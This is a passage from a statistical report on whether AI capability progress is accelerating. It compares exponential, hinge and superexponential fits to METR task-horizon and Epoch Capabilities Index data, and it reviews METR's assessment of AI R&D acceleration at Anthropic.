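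Weighting therefore weakens the evidence for acceleration when that evidence depends on the newest system, but it doesn't show that growth is steady. The interval for Opus 4.6 extends 5.5-fold above the 12-hour estimate and only 2.4-fold below it, so the true value could also be much higher. Lee concludes that nobody knows whether the apparent acceleration in early 2026 was real or a statistical artifact.

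Giving a measurement less weight also doesn't remove its bias. METR estimates that 80% of single human attempts are within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates are within a factor of four. The longest recorded task times are probably overestimates on average, which inflates the newest horizons most. To estimate the effect, METR added noise to the task times, measured how the horizons changed, and extrapolated back to zero noise. This lowered Opus 4.6's horizon by 36%, to 7 hours 38 minutes, but had little effect on systems before Opus 4.5. An upward error of that size in the last system's horizon would add 0.16 to the curvature in the invented record.

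The correction is uncertain. Adding as much noise as METR thinks is already present raised the horizon by between 0% and 150%. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) shows that the method can also over-correct. It suits recorded times that scatter around the true ones, as stopwatch measurements do. If true times scatter around the recorded ones, as they might when an expert assigns a typical value, adding noise produces a similar pattern but the correction is too large, by 5.5% to 9.9% in a simple example.

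Expert estimates matter most for long tasks, because METR measured human times for only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more. METR warns that if the estimates for the rest are systematically too high or too low, it could have misjudged how much progress accelerated in 2025. Such an error would shift the results for all the newest systems together, but ordinary weights treat their errors as independent. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a Bayesian reanalysis, treats the human times as known, and its author warns that this makes its intervals too narrow.

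### Twelve points from one scenario

A comparison of growth curves can look impressive even when the data points are not independent, as a study of humanoid robots shows. *When will androids outnumber humans?* (Zaccone, Tunstall and Ausubel, 2026) compares five curves on twelve points, from 10,000 robots in 2025 to one billion in 2050. Only the 2025 value is an estimate of an existing number. The 2050 figure comes from the bank Morgan Stanley, and the timing in between comes from the bank's scenario for robots in the United States, scaled up to the world total.

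They forced every curve through both endpoints, measured residuals in logarithms and scored the curves with the corrected Akaike information criterion,

AICc = n log(RSS/n) + 2k + 2k(k + 1)/(n − k − 1),

where RSS is the sum of squared residuals, n the number of points and k the number of free parameters. Lower is better.

| Curve | Free shape parameters | Typical error factor | AICc above the best |
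|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 0 | 7.2 | 90.1 |
| Logistic | 1 | 1.6 | 57.8 |
| Gompertz | 1 | 1.2 | 36.8 |
| Their equation, simpler form | 2 | 1.1 | 21.8 |
| Their equation, general form | 3 | 1.03 | 0 |

A difference of 90.1 favours the general equation over the exponential by more than 10¹⁹ to 1, using the usual conversion, exp(difference/2). This ratio assumes that each point is new evidence, but the points all come from a single smooth scenario. Reading 24 points off the same scenario, with the same typical errors, would raise the difference to about 190 without adding any information about robots.

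The published differences also include the two endpoints, which every curve matches by construction. With only the ten remaining points, the difference from the exponential falls to about 73. If neighbouring points had a correlation of 0.6, the twelve points would be equivalent to three independent points under the rule of thumb, too few to compute AICc for an equation with three shape parameters.

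Zaccone and colleagues state that the intermediate points are not independent observations and that the comparison doesn't establish a law of robot adoption. The comparison does show that their equation reproduces Morgan Stanley's scenario more closely than the alternatives do. They say actual yearly counts of installed robots will be the decisive test.

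## Is AI progress accelerating smoothly, or did its rate change at a date?

The superexponential curves in the earlier sections all speed up gradually. Growth could instead speed up at one moment, for instance when developers adopt a new training method, and then continue at a constant, faster rate. Statisticians call such a moment a changepoint or a break.

### A straight line with a hinge

The simplest changepoint curve is a straight line plus an added slope after an unknown date τ:

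z = a + bt + d × max(0, t − τ) + noise,

where z is the ECI or the logarithm of a time horizon. The slope is b before τ and b + d afterwards. The two pieces meet at τ, so the curve has a hinge and no jump. To allow a jump, the analyst can add a constant j to every value after τ. If d is zero and j is positive, progress leaps once and then continues at its old rate.

Suppose growth in the invented record of 14 systems follows a hinge, rising from 1.5 to 2.5 doublings a year halfway through. The closest quadratic has a curvature of 0.375 and stays within 0.12 doublings of the hinge throughout, less than a quarter of the scatter. An analyst would typically need more than 700 systems in the same 2.5 years before the data favoured the right curve by 20 to 1. The forecasts diverge much sooner, because the hinge keeps its new slope while the quadratic keeps steepening. The table gives forecasts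 in doublings above the hinge's value at the last system.

| Years past the last system | Hinge: growth per year | Hinge: forecast | Quadratic: growth per year | Quadratic: forecast | Ratio of the two levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5 | 0 | 2.9 | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| 1 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 3.7 | 3.4 | 1.9 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 5.0 | 4.4 | 7.5 | 5.5 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 12.5 | 6.7 | 24.1 | about 3,200 |

### The cost of searching for the date

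A Bayesian analyst gives the change date τ a prior, as with any other parameter. A common prior is flat over the record except near the ends, where one or two systems would determine the slope on one side of the change. The marginal likelihood then averages the fit over all possible dates and slopes.

Suppose a break is equally likely in advance to fall on any of five dates, and the Bayes factors for a break at each date against the straight line are 0.5, 1.5, 6, 2 and 0.5. The Bayes factor for a break at an unknown date is their average, 2.1. An analyst who picks the third date because it fits best, then treats it as known, will report 6.

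Conventional tests have the same problem. If the trend is straight, a test for a break at one date chosen in advance finds a "significant" break 5% of the time. If the analyst searches the middle 80% of the record for the best date and applies the same threshold, she finds one about 20% of the time. To get back to 5%, she has to require an added slope about 2.6 standard errors from zero instead of 1.96. The threshold doesn't have to rise further because hinges at neighbouring dates give almost the same curve. She can keep the 1.96 threshold if she has an independent reason for the date, such as the release of a new kind of system, and commits to it before looking at the scores.

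### One break or several?

The number of breaks also needs a prior. A simple one assumes that breaks occur at random at a constant rate. If that rate is one every 2.5 years, a 2.5-year record has a 37% chance of no breaks, 37% of one, 18% of two and 8% of three or more. Each extra break adds a date and a slope to the model, and the marginal likelihood penalises these extra parameters.

The same prior implies that breaks will also happen after the last system in the data. If each break changes the growth rate by a random amount with a standard deviation of one doubling a year, future breaks add a standard deviation of about 4.1 doublings to a five-year forecast. A hinge fitted to past data and extended without further breaks leaves out this uncertainty.

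A hinged line with several breaks is almost impossible to distinguish from a smooth curve. A line that grows at 1.4, 2.0 and 2.6 doublings a year in successive thirds of the record stays within 0.03 doublings of the quadratic from the table. The forecast then depends on the prior for the next break. If upward and downward breaks are equally likely, the central forecast keeps the latest slope. If the analyst estimates the average break from the data, and every past break was upward, the forecast keeps steepening much as the quadratic's does.

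### The ECI break of April 2024

Epoch AI searched for a break in the ECI using 149 systems released between December 2021 and December 2025, 17 of which set a record. It tried 5,000 possible dates between the 10th and 90th percentiles of the record, fitted a hinge at each and kept the date with the smallest squared error. That date was 8 April 2024, with growth of 8.3 points a year before it and 15.5 after.

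BIC, which approximates a Bayes factor, was 47.0 for the hinge and 50.4 for the straight line. Epoch AI converts this difference to a factor of 5.7 in favour of the break, counting the date as one of the hinge's four parameters. If Epoch AI had treated 8 April as known in advance, the same fits would have given a factor of about 24. A conventional test would give a p-value of about 0.7% for a known date and about 4% after allowing for the search for the date. The evidence for a break over a straight line is therefore moderate. The Bayes factor and the p-value both assume independent errors, which is doubtful for a series of record-setters.

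Epoch AI also resampled the frontier points 2,000 times. The hinge had the better BIC in about 80% of the resamples, but this is probably too high because each resample contains several copies of some systems, and a flexible curve fits these copies better. The 90% interval for the ratio of the two slopes is 1.3 to 3.1, and the interval for the date is March 2023 to August 2024.

That date interval is surprisingly early, because Epoch AI links the speed-up to reasoning models, and OpenAI released the first of those, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024. The ECI probably jumped when they appeared. A hinge can't jump, so it has to start its steeper slope early to reach the higher level in time. Epoch AI also found a break in METR's time horizons in October 2024, with growth 40% faster afterwards, and that date fits the link to reasoning models better.

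The analysis compared the hinge only with a straight line. A preference for the hinge is therefore evidence that growth sped up, but it doesn't show whether this happened suddenly or gradually.

### Eight curves on four measures

Epoch AI added smooth curves in its April 2026 report, *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* The report uses four measures:

- the ECI, extended back to March 2022 with a score for GPT-3.5;
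- the natural logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon;
- a mathematics index built from individual answers on MATH Level 5, FrontierMath, OTIS Mock AIME and MathArena;
- an index built in a similar way from WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks.

It fits eight curves to each, listed here from slowest to fastest implied growth. Time horizons are already in logarithms, so for them curve 1 is an exponential trend, and curve 7 means that the logarithm itself grows exponentially.

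| Curve | Formula | Rate of progress |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Global linear | a + bt | Constant |
| 2. Reasoning split | Separate lines for reasoning systems and others | Can jump and change slope |
| 3. Piecewise linear | A line with no break or one | Can change at a date |
| 4. Log-augmented | a + t(b + c ln t) | Rises, but ever more slowly |
| 5. Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | Rises steadily |
| 6. Power law | a + b(t + t₀)^p, p > 1 | Rises as a power of time |
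| 7. Exponential | a + be^(ct) | Rises by a constant percentage |
| 8. Hyperbolic | a + b/(t₀ − t) | Becomes infinite at t₀ |

Epoch AI uses BIC only to decide whether curve 3 gets a break. It ranks the eight curves by a form of leave-future-out cross-validation. The first training period ends in January 2024 for time horizons, June 2024 for the ECI, September 2024 for mathematics and January 2025 for WeirdML. Before looking at the results, Epoch AI chose the root mean squared error over the six months after each training period as its main score.

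Epoch AI then tested how easily the ranking changed by dropping one system at a time, or a tenth of the record in versions with daily data. Any curve that beat the overall winner in at least 5% of these trials also counted as one of the best performers. Epoch AI calls this an approximate technique, not a formal test.

The release schedule could also distort the result, since several launches close together can look like faster progress. Epoch AI therefore prepared each series in four ways. One kept only record-setting models, one kept the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and two converted the record to daily values. The broad conclusions were the same in all four.

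Three of the four measures, all except WeirdML, showed strong evidence for acceleration over a single line fitted from 2023 onwards. Across those three, separate trends for reasoning models and other systems predicted best, with reasoning models making a one-off jump and then improving two to three times as fast. On each individual measure, several other accelerating curves also did well, so Epoch AI could not determine a precise growth rate.

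A single straight line was the best model for WeirdML. That test gives systems only five attempts to submit working code and no external tools, and Epoch AI suggests that recent training has not focused on such conditions. It also notes that the series has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which is too little to detect a break reliably. The three measures that did accelerate consist mostly of programming and mathematics. In these fields a computer can check the answer, so developers can easily use reinforcement learning, which rewards correct results. Progress on tasks that are harder to check may not have sped up as much.

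The evidence for some acceleration is strong, because it appears across different measures, data selections and tests, but the evidence for a sudden change is weaker. Six months past the end of the invented record, the hinge and the quadratic differ by only 0.4 doublings, which is less than the scatter, so a six-month test is unlikely to distinguish them. Separating reasoning models from the rest also relies on hindsight, because nobody forecasting in early 2024 could have known that this would be the right way to divide the systems.

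Another limitation is that none of the eight curves has a ceiling, and Epoch AI did not allow the smooth ones to bend downwards. A recent slowdown could therefore have appeared only as a downward break in curve 3 or a shallow line for reasoning systems in curve 2.

### Two lines, 14 and 6 points a year

Epoch AI updated its comparison of reasoning and non-reasoning models with data to 1 September 2026. The frontier rises 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 for the others. On the day the first reasoning models appeared, their trend line was already 4.7 points above the non-reasoning line, or about nine months of progress at the non-reasoning rate.

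Splitting systems into reasoning and non-reasoning is nearly the same as splitting them by date. Epoch AI counts every system up to GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, as non-reasoning, with seven named exceptions, and every later system as reasoning. The two groups overlap for less than six months. Any other change in that period, such as a shift in which benchmarks the index covers, would produce much the same two trend lines.

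If progress had accelerated smoothly, the acceleration should appear in the reasoning systems' scores alone. The rate was 6 points a year in the middle of the first series (March 2024) and 14 in the middle of the second (July 2025), so under smooth acceleration it would have to rise by almost 6 points a year every year. A quadratic fitted by least squares to Epoch AI's published scores for the 13 frontier reasoning systems gives a rise of 2.6 points a year every year, with a standard error of 2.5. That is compatible with a constant rate since late 2024, but it doesn't firmly exclude smooth acceleration.

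The cause matters for the forecast because a faster rate need not last. Epoch AI describes several changes that came within a few months of one another. Developers used more computing power when running their systems, relied more on reinforcement learning late in training, and had systems write out intermediate steps. *METR Time Horizons*, an online essay, argues that if progress sped up because developers scaled up reinforcement learning, it will stay fast only while they can keep scaling quickly, probably for not much more than another year. If the faster progress came from using more computing power per answer, as the philosopher Toby Ord has argued, growth should also return to its earlier rate.

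A changepoint curve can represent a temporary speedup by adding a second break, where growth slows. In the essay's example, horizons double every 3.5 months for two years and then every seven months again. From then on, they would stay about ten times as long as they would have been without the fast period.

### Anthropic since October 2025

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) describes a later speed-up at a single developer. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR staff studied internal benchmark scores, records of computing power, staff surveys and other data, and interviewed about 15 key employees. Their main public measure is Anthropic's internal index, the AECI. They estimate that its growth has risen 1.9-fold since October 2025 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8).

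METR's overall judgement is less precise than that interval. Most of the project's staff think Anthropic is improving its systems on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but they would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. This baseline period begins just before the ECI break of April 2024, so METR is comparing recent progress with a period when the ECI was already rising fast. If Anthropic's own scores had also sped up 1.85-fold that spring, the two breaks together would have multiplied its growth rate by 3.5. Two upward breaks in under two years would look much like a smooth superexponential trend.

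METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the change. It attributes most of the present acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, but thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. The evidence for this is less direct than the AECI trend. The Indian Express reports that employees using the most capable internal system rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, double the figure from a few months earlier. Measured progress rose by far less, so such self-ratings are a poor guide to the overall pace.

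METR says its estimate may be too low if some growth rates have risen again very recently, or if the AECI understates practical effects. It says the estimate may also be too high because the AECI concentrates on tasks with checkable answers, because causes other than AI contributed, or because Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 was unusually slow, which would make any return to normal look like acceleration.

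Outsiders can check only part of this. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, including an analysis of possible bottlenecks. METR could publish its highest-level conclusions and describe what was missing, but it acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, the redactions also limited how METR could present its more detailed estimates of acceleration.

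ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reprints the response of Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder. He agreed with many of the conclusions but wrote that it is "hard to say exactly how much" AI speeds up the company's research. He defended the redactions, saying the details are commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. On 5 November he promised Anthropic's own analysis of its pace "in the coming weeks".

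Anthropic had already published a risk report in August. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the mid-July systems was low, but considers it plausible that those systems had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. KSL quotes METR's view that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration".

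### A step, a new slope or a bend?

Between October 2025 and October 2026, Anthropic made as much progress as it would have made in 1.9 years at the old rate. This doesn't by itself show that growth is now permanently faster. If 0.9 years of that progress was a one-time jump and the old rate has resumed, Anthropic will make two more years' worth of old-rate progress in the next two years. If the rate has permanently risen to 1.9 times the old one, it will make 3.8 years' worth, and if the rate is still rising, it will make more.

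Claude Mythos, a large Anthropic system from spring 2026 that scored well above trend, is the obvious candidate for a step. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, gives several ordinary explanations. One system above the line could be a fluke. Anthropic had lagged on the ECI and may have caught up. Mythos costs about five times as much to use, so Anthropic may also have increased training compute by an unusual amount. That would bring forward gains that it could not keep repeating. According to *over eight months of progress in two analyzing the mythos*, Anthropic attributed the jump to human efforts without sharing details.

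Epoch AI's scores give some support to the catching-up explanation. Claude Opus 4.5 was 3.1 points behind the best system in November 2025, and Claude Fable 5 led the index in June 2026. Anthropic's best score rose 12.5 points in those six and a half months, and about three of those points closed the gap. The remaining nine-plus points are still a faster rise than 14 points a year. METR's finding on training compute counts against the third explanation, though an interpretation of a single launch and an interpretation of a year-long trend can both be right.

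Unreleased systems provide the most direct test, because if Mythos was a one-time step, the systems after it should return to the old slope. The Indian Express lists three of them, code-named Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which finished training between July and October 2026. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that the public systems alone could fit a step at Mythos with otherwise unchanged progress, but he argues that the internal systems rule this out. Adding the latest of them raised the estimated ratio from about 1.7 to about 1.9.

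Smooth acceleration would make the estimate rise as newer systems arrive, because a curve with a single break averages the growth rate over everything after the break. But both figures lie well inside METR's interval, and three systems that one developer trained within about four months probably share methods and therefore errors. Analysts also have to date all systems in the same way. Dating older systems by release but internal ones by the end of training, three months earlier, would by itself add three months of apparent progress.

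The public frontier across all developers shows a weaker change. A hinge at 1 October 2025, fitted to the same 13 reasoning systems, rises 12.5 points a year before that date and 16.8 after it. The ratio is 1.35, with a standard error of about 0.2. The table compares this hinge with the two other curves, all fitted by least squares to Epoch AI's scores.

| Curve | Points a year in June 2026 | Points a year in January 2028 | ECI forecast for January 2028 |
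|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 14.2 | 14.2 | 184 |
| Hinge at 1 October 2025 | 16.8 | 16.8 | 189 |
| Quadratic | 16.4 | 20.4 | 191 |

BIC favors the hinge over the straight line by about 2 to 1 if October 2025 is treated as a date known in advance, but favors the straight line by 1.7 to 1 if the date counts as an estimated parameter. Treating the date as known is hard to defend, because it comes from a study of one of the developers in the series. BIC also favors the straight line over the quadratic by 1.8 to 1. These differences are too small to rule out any of the three curves. The hinge and the quadratic are only two points apart in January 2028, less than the typical uncertainty in one system's score, but by then the quadratic is rising almost four points a year faster, so the gap would widen quickly.

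## Which curve do the task-horizon data support?

METR's time-horizon data start in 2019, about three years before the ECI, and several analysts have fitted competing curves to them. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) presented the first version, which covered 170 tasks and 12 frontier systems. Horizons rose from two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 in April 2025. The fitted doubling time was 207 days, with a 95% interval from 166 to 240.

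### METR's first comparison

Kwa and colleagues compared the exponential trend with a linear trend in minutes and with a hyperbolic trend. The exponential had an R² of at least 0.96, and they report that the other two fit poorly.

The poor hyperbolic fit may be only weak evidence against hyperbolic growth in general. The simplest hyperbola, y = A/(T − t), fixes the growth exponent p at 2. To rise 3,300-fold between GPT-2 and o3, it would have to reach infinity within a day of o3's release, and half of the doublings since 2019 would fall in the six weeks before that release. *Hyperbolic trend with upcoming singularity fits METR*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes a curve with a free power, equivalent to y = A/(T − t)^q. A good exponential fit can't rule out that curve.

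A high R² is also a poor test for curvature in a series that covers almost 12 doublings. Suppose the growth rate had risen steadily from 1.3 doublings a year in 2019 to 2.5 in 2025. Without noise, a straight line fitted to evenly spaced systems on that curve would still have an R² above 0.99.

Kwa and colleagues decided against more flexible curves. A double exponential, in which the logarithm of the horizon grows exponentially, includes the exponential as a limiting case, but they expected it to overfit 12 points. They also saw no sign of levelling off, and wrote that without one it is "essentially impossible to predict" when or whether horizons will plateau. These are good reasons to publish the simplest curve, but fitting only that curve does not measure the curvature.

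### How the start date changes the doubling time

METR's January 2026 update, *Time Horizon 1.1*, gives a different doubling time for each start date. The table adds the growth that each doubling time implies and the dates when the time horizon would reach two thresholds if it kept growing at that rate from the 12 hours METR measured for Claude Opus 4.6 (released in February 2026). A working month is 167 hours, as in Kwa and colleagues' forecasts.

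| Systems released since | Doubling time | Growth per year | One working month | 125 working years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 3.6-fold | early 2028 | late 2033 |
| 2023 | 131 days | 6.9-fold | mid-2027 | early 2031 |
| 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold | early 2027 | mid-2029 |

All three rows are exponentials, but their dates for the longer threshold differ by more than four years. An analyst who drops the systems before 2024 has in effect chosen a changepoint without testing for one. In 2025, Kwa and colleagues noticed the faster recent growth but gave it little weight because it was based on seven frontier systems. They recommended a formal test for a change in slope.

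The three doubling times also give a rough check on whether growth sped up steadily. If the logarithm of the horizon followed a quadratic, the slope fitted to any period would be close to the growth rate in the middle of that period. Growth would then have risen from 1.9 doublings a year in mid-2022 to 2.8 in mid-2024, and to 4.1 only about six months later. A sudden change during 2024 fits these figures better than steady acceleration, and Epoch AI found a break in October of that year. But the periods overlap and contain few systems from before 2023.

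Some of the recent speed-up comes from the choice of tasks. When METR changed its task suite in January, its time-horizon estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. The gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5 therefore grew by 1.3 or 1.9 doublings, depending on the GPT-4 version, although the AI systems were the same. METR notes that the new doubling time lies within the old confidence interval, but that interval allows for an entirely new set of tasks. Because the two suites overlap substantially, the revision was larger than the interval suggests.

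An error in task times can have an even bigger effect if it varies with task length. Kwa and colleagues repeated their analysis on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems for which annotators had estimated the working time. The doubling time was about 70 days, compared with 143 days for the 2024 systems on METR's own tasks. The annotators' figure for the easiest problems was 3.9 minutes, but METR's testers needed 33 minutes on average for the four they tried. That error made the horizons of early systems far too short. Claude 3 Opus had a horizon of 50 seconds on these problems and 6.4 minutes on METR's tasks, while o1 had a horizon of 51 minutes on these problems and 39 minutes on METR's tasks. Errors in the time estimates probably caused most of the extra growth.

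In March 2026, METR also corrected a mistake in its fitting procedure, which lowered its estimates of recent horizons by up to 20%. If the reduction grew evenly from zero at the start of 2024, it would lengthen the 89-day doubling time by only about four days.

### Four trends in one joint fit

METR estimates each system's horizon separately and then fits a line through the results. Jonas Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, combined both steps in one Bayesian model. It uses item response theory, the same family of methods as the ECI, to estimate each system's ability together with each task's difficulty. In the model, difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans, plus a random deviation for each task. These deviations are large enough that a task one standard deviation harder than average for its length is as difficult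 as a typical task 4.7 times as long. Ability follows a trend in release date, plus a random deviation for each system.

Moss tried four trends: a straight line, a quadratic, a power of time, and an S-curve with a ceiling. The straight line is an exponential trend in horizons because ability corresponds to the logarithm of the horizon. The data ended with GPT-5.2 in December 2025. The table gives mean dates for the 50% horizon, with 95% intervals.

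| Trend in ability | One month | 125 years |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 (March 2028 – May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 – October 2033) |
| Power of time | January 2028 (May 2027 – January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 – January 2033) |
| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 – October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 – March 2032) |
| S-curve with a ceiling | almost never | almost never |

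The straight line and the quadratic reach a one-month task horizon ten months apart, and a 125-year horizon 31 months apart. Moss's months seem to be calendar months of about 730 hours, not working months of 167 hours. The straight line doubles every 4.3 months and reaches one month in September 2028. If that month were 167 hours, the line would have been at only about 50 minutes in December 2025, when METR's best measurement was nearly five hours. Counting in working time would make the straight line's dates about nine months earlier.

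The LOO scores of the four trends differ by at most about six points, and their predicted probabilities match the observed success rates equally well. Moss doesn't say what LOO left out each time. Software for such fits usually leaves out one row of data, which here would be one run or one system's results on one task. If Moss did the same, the scores hardly test the trend, and we should expect them to be close.

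Moss also fitted a trend with a singularity, a date at which horizons become infinite. The posterior for that date was practically the same as the prior, so the data provided no information about when, or whether, this happens. In the power-of-time trend, which allows growth to speed up or slow down, the posterior favoured acceleration.

The analysis did not include a test of how the results depend on the priors. Moss thought the priors were unlikely to matter with so much data, but this is doubtful for the curvature, because the thousands of runs came from only a couple of dozen systems.

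### Replies and follow-ups

Thomas Kwa, lead author on METR's original study, told Moss that METR had data going back to 2019 and that some of the trends would probably fit the older systems badly. He guessed that a straight line and a slightly accelerating power of time would do best. Moss refitted all four trends to the combined data, and the LOO differences shrank to about three points. The longer series has a kink before Claude 3.5 Sonnet (released in mid-2024) that no single smooth trend follows well.

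Tomas Korenblit, a data science undergraduate, then fitted a line with one break to the METR data. The break fell in early 2024, and the line was more than seven times as steep afterwards. The broken line received 64% of the stacking weight against a straight line, which Korenblit called "a lean, not a clear win". Nobody has reviewed this analysis, and the slope before the break must be based on very few systems.

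METR's staff objected more strongly to Moss's claim that METR overstates the 80% horizon about tenfold. The disagreement is partly about definitions. The 80% horizon can mean the length at which a system completes a task of average difficulty 80% of the time, or the length at which it completes a randomly chosen task 80% of the time. The second is shorter because very hard tasks lower the average success rate. For the best system in the data, Moss estimated about 110 minutes under the first definition and 5 minutes under the second, while METR's estimate was 42 minutes. METR replied that its curve already includes the hard tasks, and Moss conceded that the original description of METR's method was wrong.

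Alexander Barry, a statistician who works with METR, agreed that horizons should be based on randomly chosen tasks, but his own Bayesian version gave 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's. He suspects that Moss's horizons are too short because they treat errors in expert time estimates as real variation in difficulty. The dispute has little effect on the shape of the trend. Switching from average to random tasks delays the projected date of a 125-year horizon by about 20 months for the straight line and ten months for the quadratic.

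In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a LessWrong post of 29 November, ErnestScribbler (2026) added the uncertainty in human times that Moss's fit leaves out. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but the horizons changed much more. For example, counting failed human attempts raised them by 28% to 47%. The remaining risk is that METR gave harder tasks to stronger people, which would distort long and short tasks differently and so could change the doubling time. The public data don't allow a test of this.

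### A logistic with its midpoint in June 2025

Ge and colleagues argued in February 2026 that the same data support a plateau about as well as an exponential. They fitted a logistic curve to 15 frontier systems, the newest from November 2025, and its midpoint falls on 6 June 2025. The curve's mean squared error is 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential, but this is weak evidence for the logistic because the two fits minimised errors on different scales.

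Their more elaborate curve treats AI progress as the product of two technologies:

h = γ₁ × b(d) × (1 + γ₂ × r(d)),

where h is the horizon and d the release date. The function b(d) describes the underlying language model and r(d) describes reasoning, which counts only for systems trained to reason. When both are logistic, the fit puts the midpoint for language models in November 2024 and the midpoint for reasoning in June 2026. The combined forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then flattens.

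Ge and colleagues also tried exponentials for b and r, and reported a mean squared error of 2,875, compared with 204 for the logistics. They take this as a sign that logistic growth is more plausible. The comparison is weak because the exponential version reduces to a single exponential when γ₂ is close to zero. Its best fit should therefore do about as well as METR's curve or better, but its reported error is eight times that of METR's curve. Ge and colleagues fitted the model to success rates on individual tasks, so the error in minutes reflects the fitting method as well as the curve's shape.

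They support the idea of successive technologies with a theorem about the product of several logistics with evenly spaced midpoints. The product grows exponentially before the first midpoint. Between the first and the last, its logarithm follows a parabola that bends down, so its percentage growth rate keeps falling. The growth rate of METR's horizons rose instead. The fitted version can also accelerate, because its reasoning factor starts near 1 and rises later, but the theorem doesn't explain this acceleration, which is the most striking feature of the data.

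Ge and colleagues said that they were not offering a rigorous forecast, that continued exponential growth was plausible, and that another breakthrough on the scale of reasoning could keep progress going. They also acknowledged that they had tested their curves only on the data used to fit them.

Later measurements contradict the simple logistic. The curve reaches half its ceiling at the midpoint, and o3 had a horizon of 110 minutes seven weeks before then, so the ceiling can't be much above four hours. METR measured about 12 hours for Opus 4.6 and 16 hours or more for Claude Mythos Preview. Measurement error is unlikely to explain the discrepancy, since even the lower end of METR's interval for Opus 4.6 is five hours, and METR's estimate for that model from private tasks alone is over seven.

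The same measurements also contradict METR's original exponential. Kwa and colleagues' central forecast, which doubles every 207 days and reaches 167 hours in mid-2029, implies a horizon of about 2.6 hours in February 2026, less than a quarter of what METR measured. The two-technology curve was close to the exponential at that date, so it was also too low.

The failure rules out a plateau at about four hours but not a higher one. Moss's S-curve usually levels off below a calendar month, which is compatible with a system having a horizon of 12 or 16 hours. Evidence on ceilings may have to come from outside the series. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR's study of Anthropic found no major obstacle in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but METR said it had no confidence in that conclusion.

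### Did easy tasks create the acceleration?

Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks in the range from 2 to 30 minutes were about equally hard for AI systems, which could have produced a burst of apparent acceleration as the frontier crossed that range. It did so between GPT-4 in March 2023, at about 4 minutes, and the second version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in October 2024, at 29 minutes. This is close to when growth appears to have sped up, so the tasks are a plausible cause.

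Horizons doubled about every 200 days while the frontier was inside that range, and about every 100 days after that, up to Opus 4.6. If the equally hard tasks had created a burst, growth should have been fastest inside the range. These figures combine two editions of METR's task suite, but the revision alone is unlikely to explain a difference this large.

METR's chart also has less of this distortion than one might expect. Nguyen and Fithian estimated each system's ability directly, without converting it to minutes. When they rescaled the estimates to match METR's horizons, the two series were almost identical (R² = 0.996). METR's straight-line conversion from difficulty to time uses results on tasks of every length, which reduces the effect of the unusual range. METR's published horizons therefore behave like an ability score expressed in minutes, and their acceleration is an acceleration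 in that score.

Nguyen and Fithian's flexible conversion still predicts success better than the straight-line version. They divided the 79 families of similar tasks into five groups, predicted each group from the other four and scored the predictions in 12 ways. The flexible conversion did better on all 12. Most of the gain came from systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and some of these systems' new horizon estimates fell outside METR's 95% intervals. For the strongest systems the two methods nearly agree, so the choice between them hardly affects the latest part of the trend. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that METR's horizons have grown exponentially.

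*BRIDGE* (2026) supports the simpler conversion. It estimates task difficulty from AI results on several benchmarks, finds that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time, and gets a doubling time of about six months. The two findings are compatible if the flat range is a local exception within a much wider range over which difficulty rises.

METR's suite in early 2026 had no tasks longer than 30 hours, so nobody knows whether difficulty keeps rising in the same way beyond that length. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why it must. If very long tasks are all about equally hard, horizons will rise sharply even if ability does not accelerate. AI 2027 relied on a similar idea to defend its superexponential curve. If difficulty instead rises more steeply, the result will look like a slowdown. Forecasts of a 125-year horizon therefore extrapolate two curves, one for ability over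 time and one for difficulty over task length.

### The top of the range

The newest systems matter most for judging curvature, and their horizons depend heavily on how METR fits the success curve. For example, Opus 4.6 occasionally fails very easy tasks. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that changing all of the model's results on tasks under 15 minutes to successes lowered its 50% horizon from 12 hours to 9, even though the changed results were strictly better. Without the easy failures, the fitted curve could drop more steeply, so it crossed 50% at a shorter task length.

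METR tried about ten other success curves. Reasonable choices lowered the 50% horizons of recent systems by up to 35% and raised their 80% horizons by up to 100%. In a test that left out whole task families, a logistic with the same steepness for every system predicted best. Most plausible changes to the method lower the 50% horizons of the newest systems, and so reduce the apparent upward bend. METR considers the small number of tasks a bigger problem than any of these choices.

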